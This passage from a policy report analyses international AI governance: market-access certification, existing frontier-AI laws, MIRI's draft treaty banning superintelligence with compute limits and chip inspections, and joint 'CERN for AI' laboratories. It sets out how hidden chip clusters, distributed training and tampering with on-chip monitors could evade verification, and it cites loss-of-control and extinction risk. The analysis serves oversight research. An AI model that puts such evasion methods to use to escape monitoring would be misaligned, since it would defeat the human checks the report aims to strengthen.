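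Lost revenue also overstates the damage, because the developer no longer pays to serve the customers it has lost. If serving them costs half of the revenue they brought in, the loss is half of the lost revenue.

| States that close their markets | Lost sales, airtight ban | Lost sales, half the ban leaks | Lost profit, half the ban leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
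| Europe, Japan, India, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states | $40 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Every state except the United States | $50 billion | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |

Under the most realistic assumptions, shown in the last column, a group of every country except the United States buys only just enough from the developer to make complying cheaper than losing the sales. In general, the group's share of the developer's sales has to exceed the cost of compliance divided by the product of total sales, the fraction of sales that the ban actually stops, and the profit margin. Here that threshold is 12 ÷ (100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 48 percent.

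The result depends heavily on what the standard requires. If the developer had to shelve a model that would have earned it $30 billion a year, the same formula gives 120 percent, which is more than its total worldwide sales. Closed markets can therefore enforce fairly cheap duties, such as audits and incident reports, but are unlikely to enforce a halt on their own.

Export bans could be much stronger. A developer that cannot buy chips stands to lose its home sales too, and a handful of suppliers might be enough to threaten that. But getting them to act would be difficult. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports opposition in the Netherlands to a new measure against China's access to chips, and the Dutch would presumably be even more reluctant to cut off the United States. A ban also may not hold for long. According to the Australian Institute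 of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls. The controls were supposed to prevent such hardware. The United States could also retaliate by withholding its models, as it did to foreign users of Mythos.

The example also leaves out the need for national legislation. The IAIO certifies states, so a developer that is willing to comply still loses its markets if its government won't legislate. It would have to lobby for a law or move abroad. Trager and colleagues mention tying trade to the monitoring of individual companies, but they expect controversy and worry that it would make the certificate less desirable. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU states to set conditions for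 companies directly, requiring testing before release and independent audits in return for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This looks easier to start, since it needs no new law in Washington.

### Which existing laws would pass an audit

Suppose the audit looked in binding law for testing by outsiders, incident reports that cover unreleased models, and a power to stop a dangerous system.

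The European Union comes closest to enforcing standards through market access. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

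*For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) points out that the EU's July 2026 revision of the Act left these rules intact. An auditor would still object that the rules do not cover unreleased models, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

In the United States, individual states have written the binding rules for frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027, to developers above the same revenue threshold.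 It also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains this requirement in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

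These penalties are tiny for the largest companies. A $1 million fine would cost the developer in the example 0.001 percent of its annual sales, whereas the EU's maximum, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be $3 billion. Auditors following FATF's model would also check whether anybody enforces the law, and California's attorney general has not confirmed an investigation into the alleged breach by OpenAI. The auditors would also have to decide whether three states can earn a certificate for the whole country. The state laws cover more of the industry than that number suggests, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, but Congress could override them at any time.

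Federal arrangements would add little. A June 2026 executive order on the security of frontier models relies on voluntary measures, according to Haggard and McKinney. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a committee of each company's board should have reviewed compliance.

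The pact's content is sensible and overlaps with what Trager wants, but nothing compels a company to follow it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* makes this its main complaint. An audit limited to American statutes and orders would have to fail the pact.

The US government has nevertheless shown with Fable 5 that it can stop a model without a law from Congress designed for the purpose. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, developers can lose their main products with little warning. A certificate should require a published rule about when the state will step in.

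China has no general AI act, but it regulates generative AI through its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Fines come from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, which leaves much the same gap as the European rules. Risse describes China's digital law as extensive but loyal to the principle of party rule, and in constant tension with human rights. China would probably meet a requirement that regulators be able to stop a system, but it would have more trouble showing that its evaluators are independent.

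So none of the three would pass in full, and the EU would need the fewest changes. The scheme could still work. More than two decades after FATF was founded, compliance with its recommendations was 36 percent. But if the body certified nobody in its first years, there would be no group of certified states to close their markets, and the founders would be tempted to set the first standard low enough that they could pass.

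### Slow standards, large developers and powerful states

AI standards go out of date quickly. The 2023 paper's example threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is one hundredth of the one California adopted two years later, though Trager and colleagues warned that regulators would have to keep adjusting the number. Standards can also be late. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because, as Haggard and McKinney explain, the necessary standards and tools were not ready.

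Trager's example of fast change, the rules FATF adopted after September 11, 2001, gives only limited reason to expect that AI standards could change as quickly. Banks could apply methods they already used to terrorist financing, but there is no agreed test for whether people can still supervise AI that develops its own successor.

Secrecy slows the work further. If a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, a FLOP threshold set the year before will miss dangerous models, but the developer has a strong incentive to keep the discovery secret. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the IAEA, which persuades states to share intelligence by restricting it to a few staff who sign nondisclosure agreements. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the need for it. They expect such procedures to ease the problem but not fully solve it.

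Large developers will want a say in the standards, and the body would struggle without their knowledge. The heads of the three leading American AI companies already published their own plans for regulation in June and July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a system modeled on the FAA, with mandatory third-party tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons, loss of control and automated research, and legal authority to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

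Amodei's plan is stricter than any American law now in force, so industry influence does not always mean weaker rules. But it can let the largest companies decide which risks count and write requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. The 2023 paper, two of whose authors worked at Microsoft, treats industry capture as a constant danger. It points to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic interests equal votes in its assembly. Something similar could work for AI, although certifying AI would depend on secrets that only the companies hold, a problem timber certification does not have.

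The hardest problem is getting powerful states to take part. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry internationally when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Certification does not address the American objection, but it addresses part of the Chinese one, because Chinese regulators would examine Chinese models. Other states would then have to trust those regulators.

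According to the Bulgarian summary, Trager would offer both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt them from the rules. Either country could therefore block a standard it disliked. If they stay out, Trager would start without them and rely on the markets and suppliers of Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. In the example above, that group fell slightly short when half the ban leaked and the developer counted its lost profits, but it would succeed if less than 40 percent leaked.

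Britain may soon test whether such a group can form. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the British presidency of the G20 to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", The National reports. He aims to agree a pact on common AI standards at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027, but this would need American and Chinese approval, according to a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. A coalition that waits for both approvals loses the main advantage of starting small. It might also face competition, since the twenty-nine states that signed up to the new AI organisation in Shanghai could one day recognise their own standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that no single body could do the whole job and that overlapping institutions were more likely.

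Even if every state joined, the regime would not cover some of the most dangerous work. Trager accepts that it could not stop secret state programmes unless states also tracked chips and allowed on-site inspections. It would also fail to cover military programmes that states run openly. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds comparable exceptions in other countries. A state could therefore be certified while its armed forces built a system that its companies were forbidden to build.

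## A treaty limiting superintelligence, with an inspection agency

Trade pressure might get companies to accept audits and report incidents, but it probably would not stop them from training their next models. Some researchers therefore want a treaty that halts such training everywhere, with inspectors to check that it has stopped. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025.

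The treaty would ban superintelligence, which MIRI's team defines as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, most of the fifteen articles restrict the large training runs, unsupervised chips and research that could lead to one. The treaty would treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

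### Limits on training and chips

The ban would cover training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the plan beforehand, open its code and data to the treaty's technical staff, and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, but further training of those models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. The technical staff could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

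These limits are very strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times as much computing as the ban would allow, and by then 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests a ceiling ten times higher than MIRI's. According to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Miotti and the physicist Anthony Aguirre would each set the ceiling a thousand times higher than MIRI's. MIRI's team chose a low limit because nobody knows at what level of computing the danger begins, and because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing every year.

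The treaty would also control hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a facility its government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the type, number and location of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but many smaller clusters would have to move into supervised buildings. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, because MIRI's own schedule allows two years for finding the smallest clusters.

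The technical staff would track each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared facility. Any plant where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither the chips nor the machines that make them. Inspectors at the declared facilities would check that the chips run existing models and do not train forbidden ones. If the inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

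### How far an unregistered cluster could get

The largest cluster that escapes registration has the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The time it needs to reach the training limit is

time = limit in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity used)

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about 1,978 trillion at the coarser 8-bit precision. MIRI's team assumes 8-bit training that uses half the chips' capacity, which is optimistic from a cheat's point of view but realistic. That gives

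10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.978 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

Two years is long enough to deter most people. But the same cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, and the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of older models in 73 days. The registration rule therefore protects the main ban fairly well but does much less to stop someone from illegally improving an existing model.

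The two-year estimate also assumes that algorithms don't improve. Historically, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continues for two more years, the 16 chips could take 81 days to train a model as capable as one that takes them two years now. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the limits whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing, but inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters after each cut.

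### Limits on research

MIRI's team therefore also wants to restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and advances in designing and making AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to only monitor, and each country would punish violations under its own law. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made a broad class of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

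Small experiments are the main difficulty for inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number allowed in an unregistered cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

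Most researchers also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. It might hold for human researchers, of whom perhaps tens of thousands matter. But AI systems increasingly do the research themselves, and they are easy to copy and much harder to find than people.

### Two governments in charge

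An Executive Council would run the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, appoint the Director-General who leads the technical staff, and have the power to veto the staff's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the computing limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

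The consensus rule leaves a serious gap in challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Under the draft, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but the Council would first have to agree to each inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled the procedure, does not let the accused state refuse an inspection, though Scher notes that no state has ever used the convention's procedure. Under MIRI's version, the two powers would depend heavily on their own intelligence services. The draft allows for this by forbidding states to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring.

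A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If these failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

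MIRI's team spells this out because it believes a known threat deters better than a vague one. But members could also attack states that never joined and so promised nothing, and attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

A member could leave after twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and its chip-making equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. MIRI's team had in mind North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and kept developing bombs despite sanctions. The rule might work against a small country, but a great power that left in order to race ahead would have little reason to surrender its chips first. MIRI mentions stronger options that it left out of the treaty text, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable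 each other's clusters.

### How inspectors would catch a violation

A cheater could misuse declared chips or use hidden ones. Hidden chips are the harder problem, and how hard depends mostly on the size of the cluster. The times below use MIRI's assumptions about speed, and the descriptions of large and small sites come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When MIRI's schedule would have it registered | What an outsider can see |
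|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A huge site with the power use of a small city |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2, if just above the limit | Nothing distinctive |

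Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that on-site inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. But counting does not show what the chips compute. To check that, inspectors could rerun a sample of the work that an operator declares, but only in a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets, and developing one would take years.

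A simpler option is to let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the building. Such a group can run a model that answers users' questions but is of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough to limit the chips this way.

Inspectors would still miss any site that nobody had declared or suspected. Distributed training, which spreads one training run across many data centres, would give them far more sites to visit, and training methods that need less communication would make the limit on communication speed between chips ineffective. Better algorithms would let a violator do prohibited training with fewer hours of unauthorised use of declared chips.

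**Chip records** are already useful because few companies make the parts, and only three produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. Smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, according to MIRI's team. Knowing who owns a chip also does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI had linked only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

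Better algorithms make each missing chip more dangerous, though they do not make chips harder to count. Distributed training adds to the problem because an owner could use missing chips without bringing them together. Consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis, could become another gap.

**Remote sensing** doesn't require the observed country's permission. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but outsiders don't know by how much. Electricity records have similar limits, because many ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a cluster of 100 H100s. Of the five methods, this one would lose the most effectiveness as technology improves. If computing needs fell by two-thirds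 each year, a project that now takes 100,000 chips would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the size below which the software missed sites. An owner could also split 10,000 chips among ten sites, each hard to detect.

**Whistleblowers** can expose a project that leaves no visible trace, and governments could set up reporting channels quickly. Scher points to an American programme that pays informants on financial crime 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would add asylum for informants and their families. A project with a small, loyal staff might still keep its secret. Better algorithms would let small teams do the work, and if AI did the research, few people would be left to report it. Distributed training might make exposure slightly more likely, because more sites usually need more staff.

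**Devices built into hardware** are the least ready. A chip could prove its approximate location by how quickly it answers servers around the world, but someone who extracted its secret key could fake the answer. A more ambitious design adds a secure processor that checks what the chip is doing, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, MIRI's team expected ideal devices to take another two to five years. Chips without these devices would go unmonitored, and a determined state might break the devices. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on each chip would become too generous. Distributed training could get around a cap on cluster size unless the device also controlled which other chips it could talk to.

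*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers in Mint, proposes avoiding some of this monitoring by changing what factories make. Factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would be allowed to make only chips that run approved ones, in some cases with the model's weights built into the circuit. As older chips went out of service, fewer people could train large models. The researchers believe such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Someone would still have to find and monitor the older chips until they were gone.

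The system is therefore weakest at finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors cannot rule out the existence of a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 300 times the treaty's limit.

### What carries over from nuclear inspection

MIRI's team borrowed much of the treaty from nuclear arms control, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also favours a body like the IAEA for AI. Some of the comparison holds up well. The IAEA watches more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, and a data centre is at least as easy to fit with cameras as a reactor. The central bargain would also be the same, with states that accept supervision getting to use the technology. Intelligence from member states has helped the IAEA find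 undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency would need the same help to find hidden chips.

Inspectors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but AI chips give off no such signal, and a model's weights can be copied thousands of times. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear bombs. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima to give countries a shared understanding of the danger.

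The NPT has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states low, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. That is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons. If MIRI's team is right about superintelligence, a treaty limiting it would also have to meet a higher standard, because a single failure could be fatal.

The NPT also lets five powers keep their weapons, and most inspections take place in other countries. MIRI's proposal would open the two strongest states to inspection. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Each side's inspectors were stationed outside the other's former missile factories and could weigh and sometimes X-ray the trucks that came out, but they could not go in. Data centre inspectors would have to go inside, at least until the hardware devices work.

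Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 studies for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Most of the studies that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress how poorly the model fits. One exception is a 2023 analysis of arms control, which argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if states focus on chips and develop the methods early. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her argument is reasonable, but it supports studying the IAEA much more than copying it.

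The failed Baruch Plan is perhaps the most relevant warning, because the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. China, which has only a fraction of America's computing capacity, might view a freeze the same way. MIRI's team tries to address this concern by giving China an equal vote and veto. Americans could object that the treaty would give up their country's lead, which the team admits it would.

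### The case for a halt

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how far to go. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders replied that this was not enough and asked President Trump and President Xi to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to 'hit the brakes' on AI* (2026). Sanders then unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry, as Barrett reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Some expert groups ask only for an agreement on red lines, which would forbid particular behaviours or uses outright.

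MIRI's treaty would last until the danger has passed, which could take decades. The team argues that developers cannot reliably control the goals of the systems they train, or predict when a model will become dangerous. Licensing would not solve this, because regulators do not know how to make superintelligence safe either. Governments also cannot wait for a clear warning, because once a dangerous model exists, they have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. The halt has to be global because a single project anywhere could threaten everyone. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

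The case for such a treaty depends mostly on the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent said that if AI comes to outperform people at every task, the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, is at least 10 percent. These estimates are judgements, since nobody can measure the risk, but governments restrict nuclear plants over much smaller risks. Even someone who thinks the researchers overestimate the risk tenfold therefore has reason to take the proposal seriously.

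### Objections to the treaty

**Lost benefits.** MIRI's team accepts that a halt would deprive the world of useful technology and hurt financial markets, but replies that people could keep using today's models and continue to develop specialised ones. This reply has become stronger in one way since 2025, because today's models can do much more. But the world would also give up more by stopping now, because these models have begun to solve famous scientific problems and their successors would probably solve more. The researchers writing in Mint suggest a compromise in which scientists could use chips capable of training in a few places under international supervision.

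States that comply with the treaty could fall behind one that cheats. As the figures on hidden clusters show, no inspector could guarantee that everyone stays below 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty might work anyway, since a small violation would not produce superintelligence. The Mint piece argues that going well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the owner would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were being used for something else.

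Suppose such a project needs 300,000 chips. A hidden cluster of 10,000 is 30 times too small, but at the historical pace of progress, better algorithms would close that gap in about three years. For a cluster of 100,000, they would take only one year. If the ban on research slowed progress to a tenth of its old pace, these periods would stretch to about thirty years and ten years. So the treaty's success depends less on how well satellites work than on whether states can restrain research, which they would find hardest to verify.

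AI that does research makes this much worse. MIRI's team wanted to halt AI development before such systems existed. In August 2025 it judged that the models of the time were not obviously speeding up progress toward superintelligence by much, but that judgement is now out of date. A treaty signed in 2027 would also have to control how people use existing models, and MIRI's team could not say how difficult that would be.

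One objection to the draft treaty is that it would concentrate power, since governments would track chips, interview researchers and watch where they work. MIRI's team replies that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a company to build a superintelligence that obeys it, but it doesn't address the imbalance of power among the treaty's members. The two Council members could agree on amendments that would bind everyone. Other governments could make recommendations and attend a conference every three years, and they could leave only by giving up their large AI clusters. Enlarging the Council, or requiring a majority of members to approve amendments, would make the treaty fairer but slower to adapt.

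MIRI's team wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty. Miotti, who supports a ban, concedes in Persuasion that the US government has little interest in international cooperation, but replies that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation. According to a RAND study that Hatz reviews, however, the superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each could destroy the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from everyone else. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI. They did agree in November 2024, The Korea Times notes, that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, but neither had to give up a product or a lead in AI to do so.

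MIRI's team therefore outlines a slower approach. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification, then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other before very large training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after testing the inspections on each other. These early steps would be worth taking even if a ban never followed, since any serious agreement on AI will need ways to check chips. But they take years, and Miotti warned in *Persuasion* that the chance to monitor AI hardware may not last much longer than that.

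## A joint international laboratory

MIRI's treaty would end competition between AI developers by banning most of their work. Governments could instead do some of that work together. People usually call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries have shared the cost of very large machines since 1954.

People use the name "CERN for AI" for different things. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, found fourteen prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. Some would test models, some would build them, and some are mainly meant to make European industry competitive. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) describes five concepts and finds no consistent view of what such a body is for. A discussion of safety needs to distinguish only three kinds: shared computing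 power, a laboratory for safety research, and a single project that would build AGI on behalf of its members. CERN itself is developing a model with the French company Mistral, but only for analysing particle collisions, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

### Shared computing power

Governments have put substantial money into this version, mostly in Europe. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU wanted to repeat CERN's success with AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. A Commission spokeswoman later called the reference to CERN symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Little of von der Leyen's €200 billion figure was new public money. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, traces €150 billion of it to pledges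 from private investors and the other €50 billion largely to existing programmes.

The Commission opened a call for seven gigafactories in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Governments and the EU would provide up to €10 billion and companies at least €20 billion. But the Commission can commit only about €1 billion until the EU agrees on its next long-term budget, as Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* explains. Governments would get computing time in proportion to what they paid, and could pass it on to research centres. Companies would cover the running costs by selling services.

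In June 2026 the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, as Pala (2026) reports in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. The consortium won up to 2.5 percent of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to *Sovereign Compute*. Outside the EU's programmes, a network called ICAIN pools computing power, data and talent from several parts of the world, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

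The newest project looks more like a laboratory. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts the first phase at more than €1 billion, some of it provided as computing time and engineering help. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. A consortium of states will own the non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose projects. The founders have not yet chosen the licences for the models it will publish.

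The seven states are also considering giving EFAI 100 million hours of GPU time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. At the speed MIRI's team assumed for H100s, those chips would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, enough for a training run above California's threshold for frontier models. But the laboratory plans to divide the time among many projects, and nobody has yet said which machines will provide it or whether enough of them can work together.

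Some scientists who campaigned for a CERN for AI are unimpressed by the EU's efforts. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, published by Science|Business, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories, give six reasons for CERN's success. CERN rests on a treaty, takes only public money, and is independent of companies and of any single government. Each country sends one delegate to represent its government and another to represent its scientists. Funding lasts for decades, the work happens in one place, and visiting researchers take what they learn home. Hoos and Irgens were writing about the Commission's earlier schemes, but EFAI would not meet their criteria either, because it depends on company money and its first commitments last only five years.

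Other plans are more public or much larger. Italy's Democratic Party supports a manifesto by the physicist Giorgio Parisi for a public centre. It would cost its member countries €700 million to €1 billion a year at first, according to Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi*. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wants €30 billion to €35 billion over three years for its plan. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an EU Joint Undertaking, a legal form that lets the EU share a project with states and companies.

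All this would improve safety only a little. Academics with more computing power could measure dangerous capabilities in large open models, which few of them can afford to do now. But they would still have no access to the closed models at the frontier. And if a project publishes its model's weights, as EUROPA intends to, it cannot shut the model down later.

### A laboratory for safety research

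Chatham House considers a body, funded by member governments, that would study the safety of other people's models instead of building the most capable ones. It could produce things that companies have little reason to supply, such as shared robustness tests, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases. Supporters have included the computer scientist Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute.

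Such a laboratory would mainly help with measurement and independent access. With its own data centre, it could also run experiments that are too expensive for most outside evaluators, such as retraining a model without part of its data to find the cause of a failure.

But the companies would keep control of their models. The laboratory would need access to the models and their training data, but the companies' promises to give researchers access are voluntary. Chatham House thinks a treaty organisation might be well placed to negotiate access, because its legal immunities protect it from political pressure. Immunities alone seem unlikely to persuade a company to hand over an unreleased model.

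Secrecy is also difficult, because some tests require a copy of the model and each additional copy increases the risk of theft. Research on how models work internally may be possible with older models. Researchers in a separate institute would also see less of what happens inside the companies, a worry that Ho and colleagues had already raised about their AI Safety Project. None of the funded European projects is a laboratory of this kind. EFAI's announced topics are models of the physical world, training methods, simulation and tools for science.

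### One project to build AGI

The most ambitious version would bring frontier AI development under joint control. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes merging the leading efforts into one highly secure and transparent project. The most concrete design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which says that some of its details are almost certainly wrong.

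Forethought, a research group, would start with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four host essential parts of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. Members would invest in the project, receive shares and ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the models.

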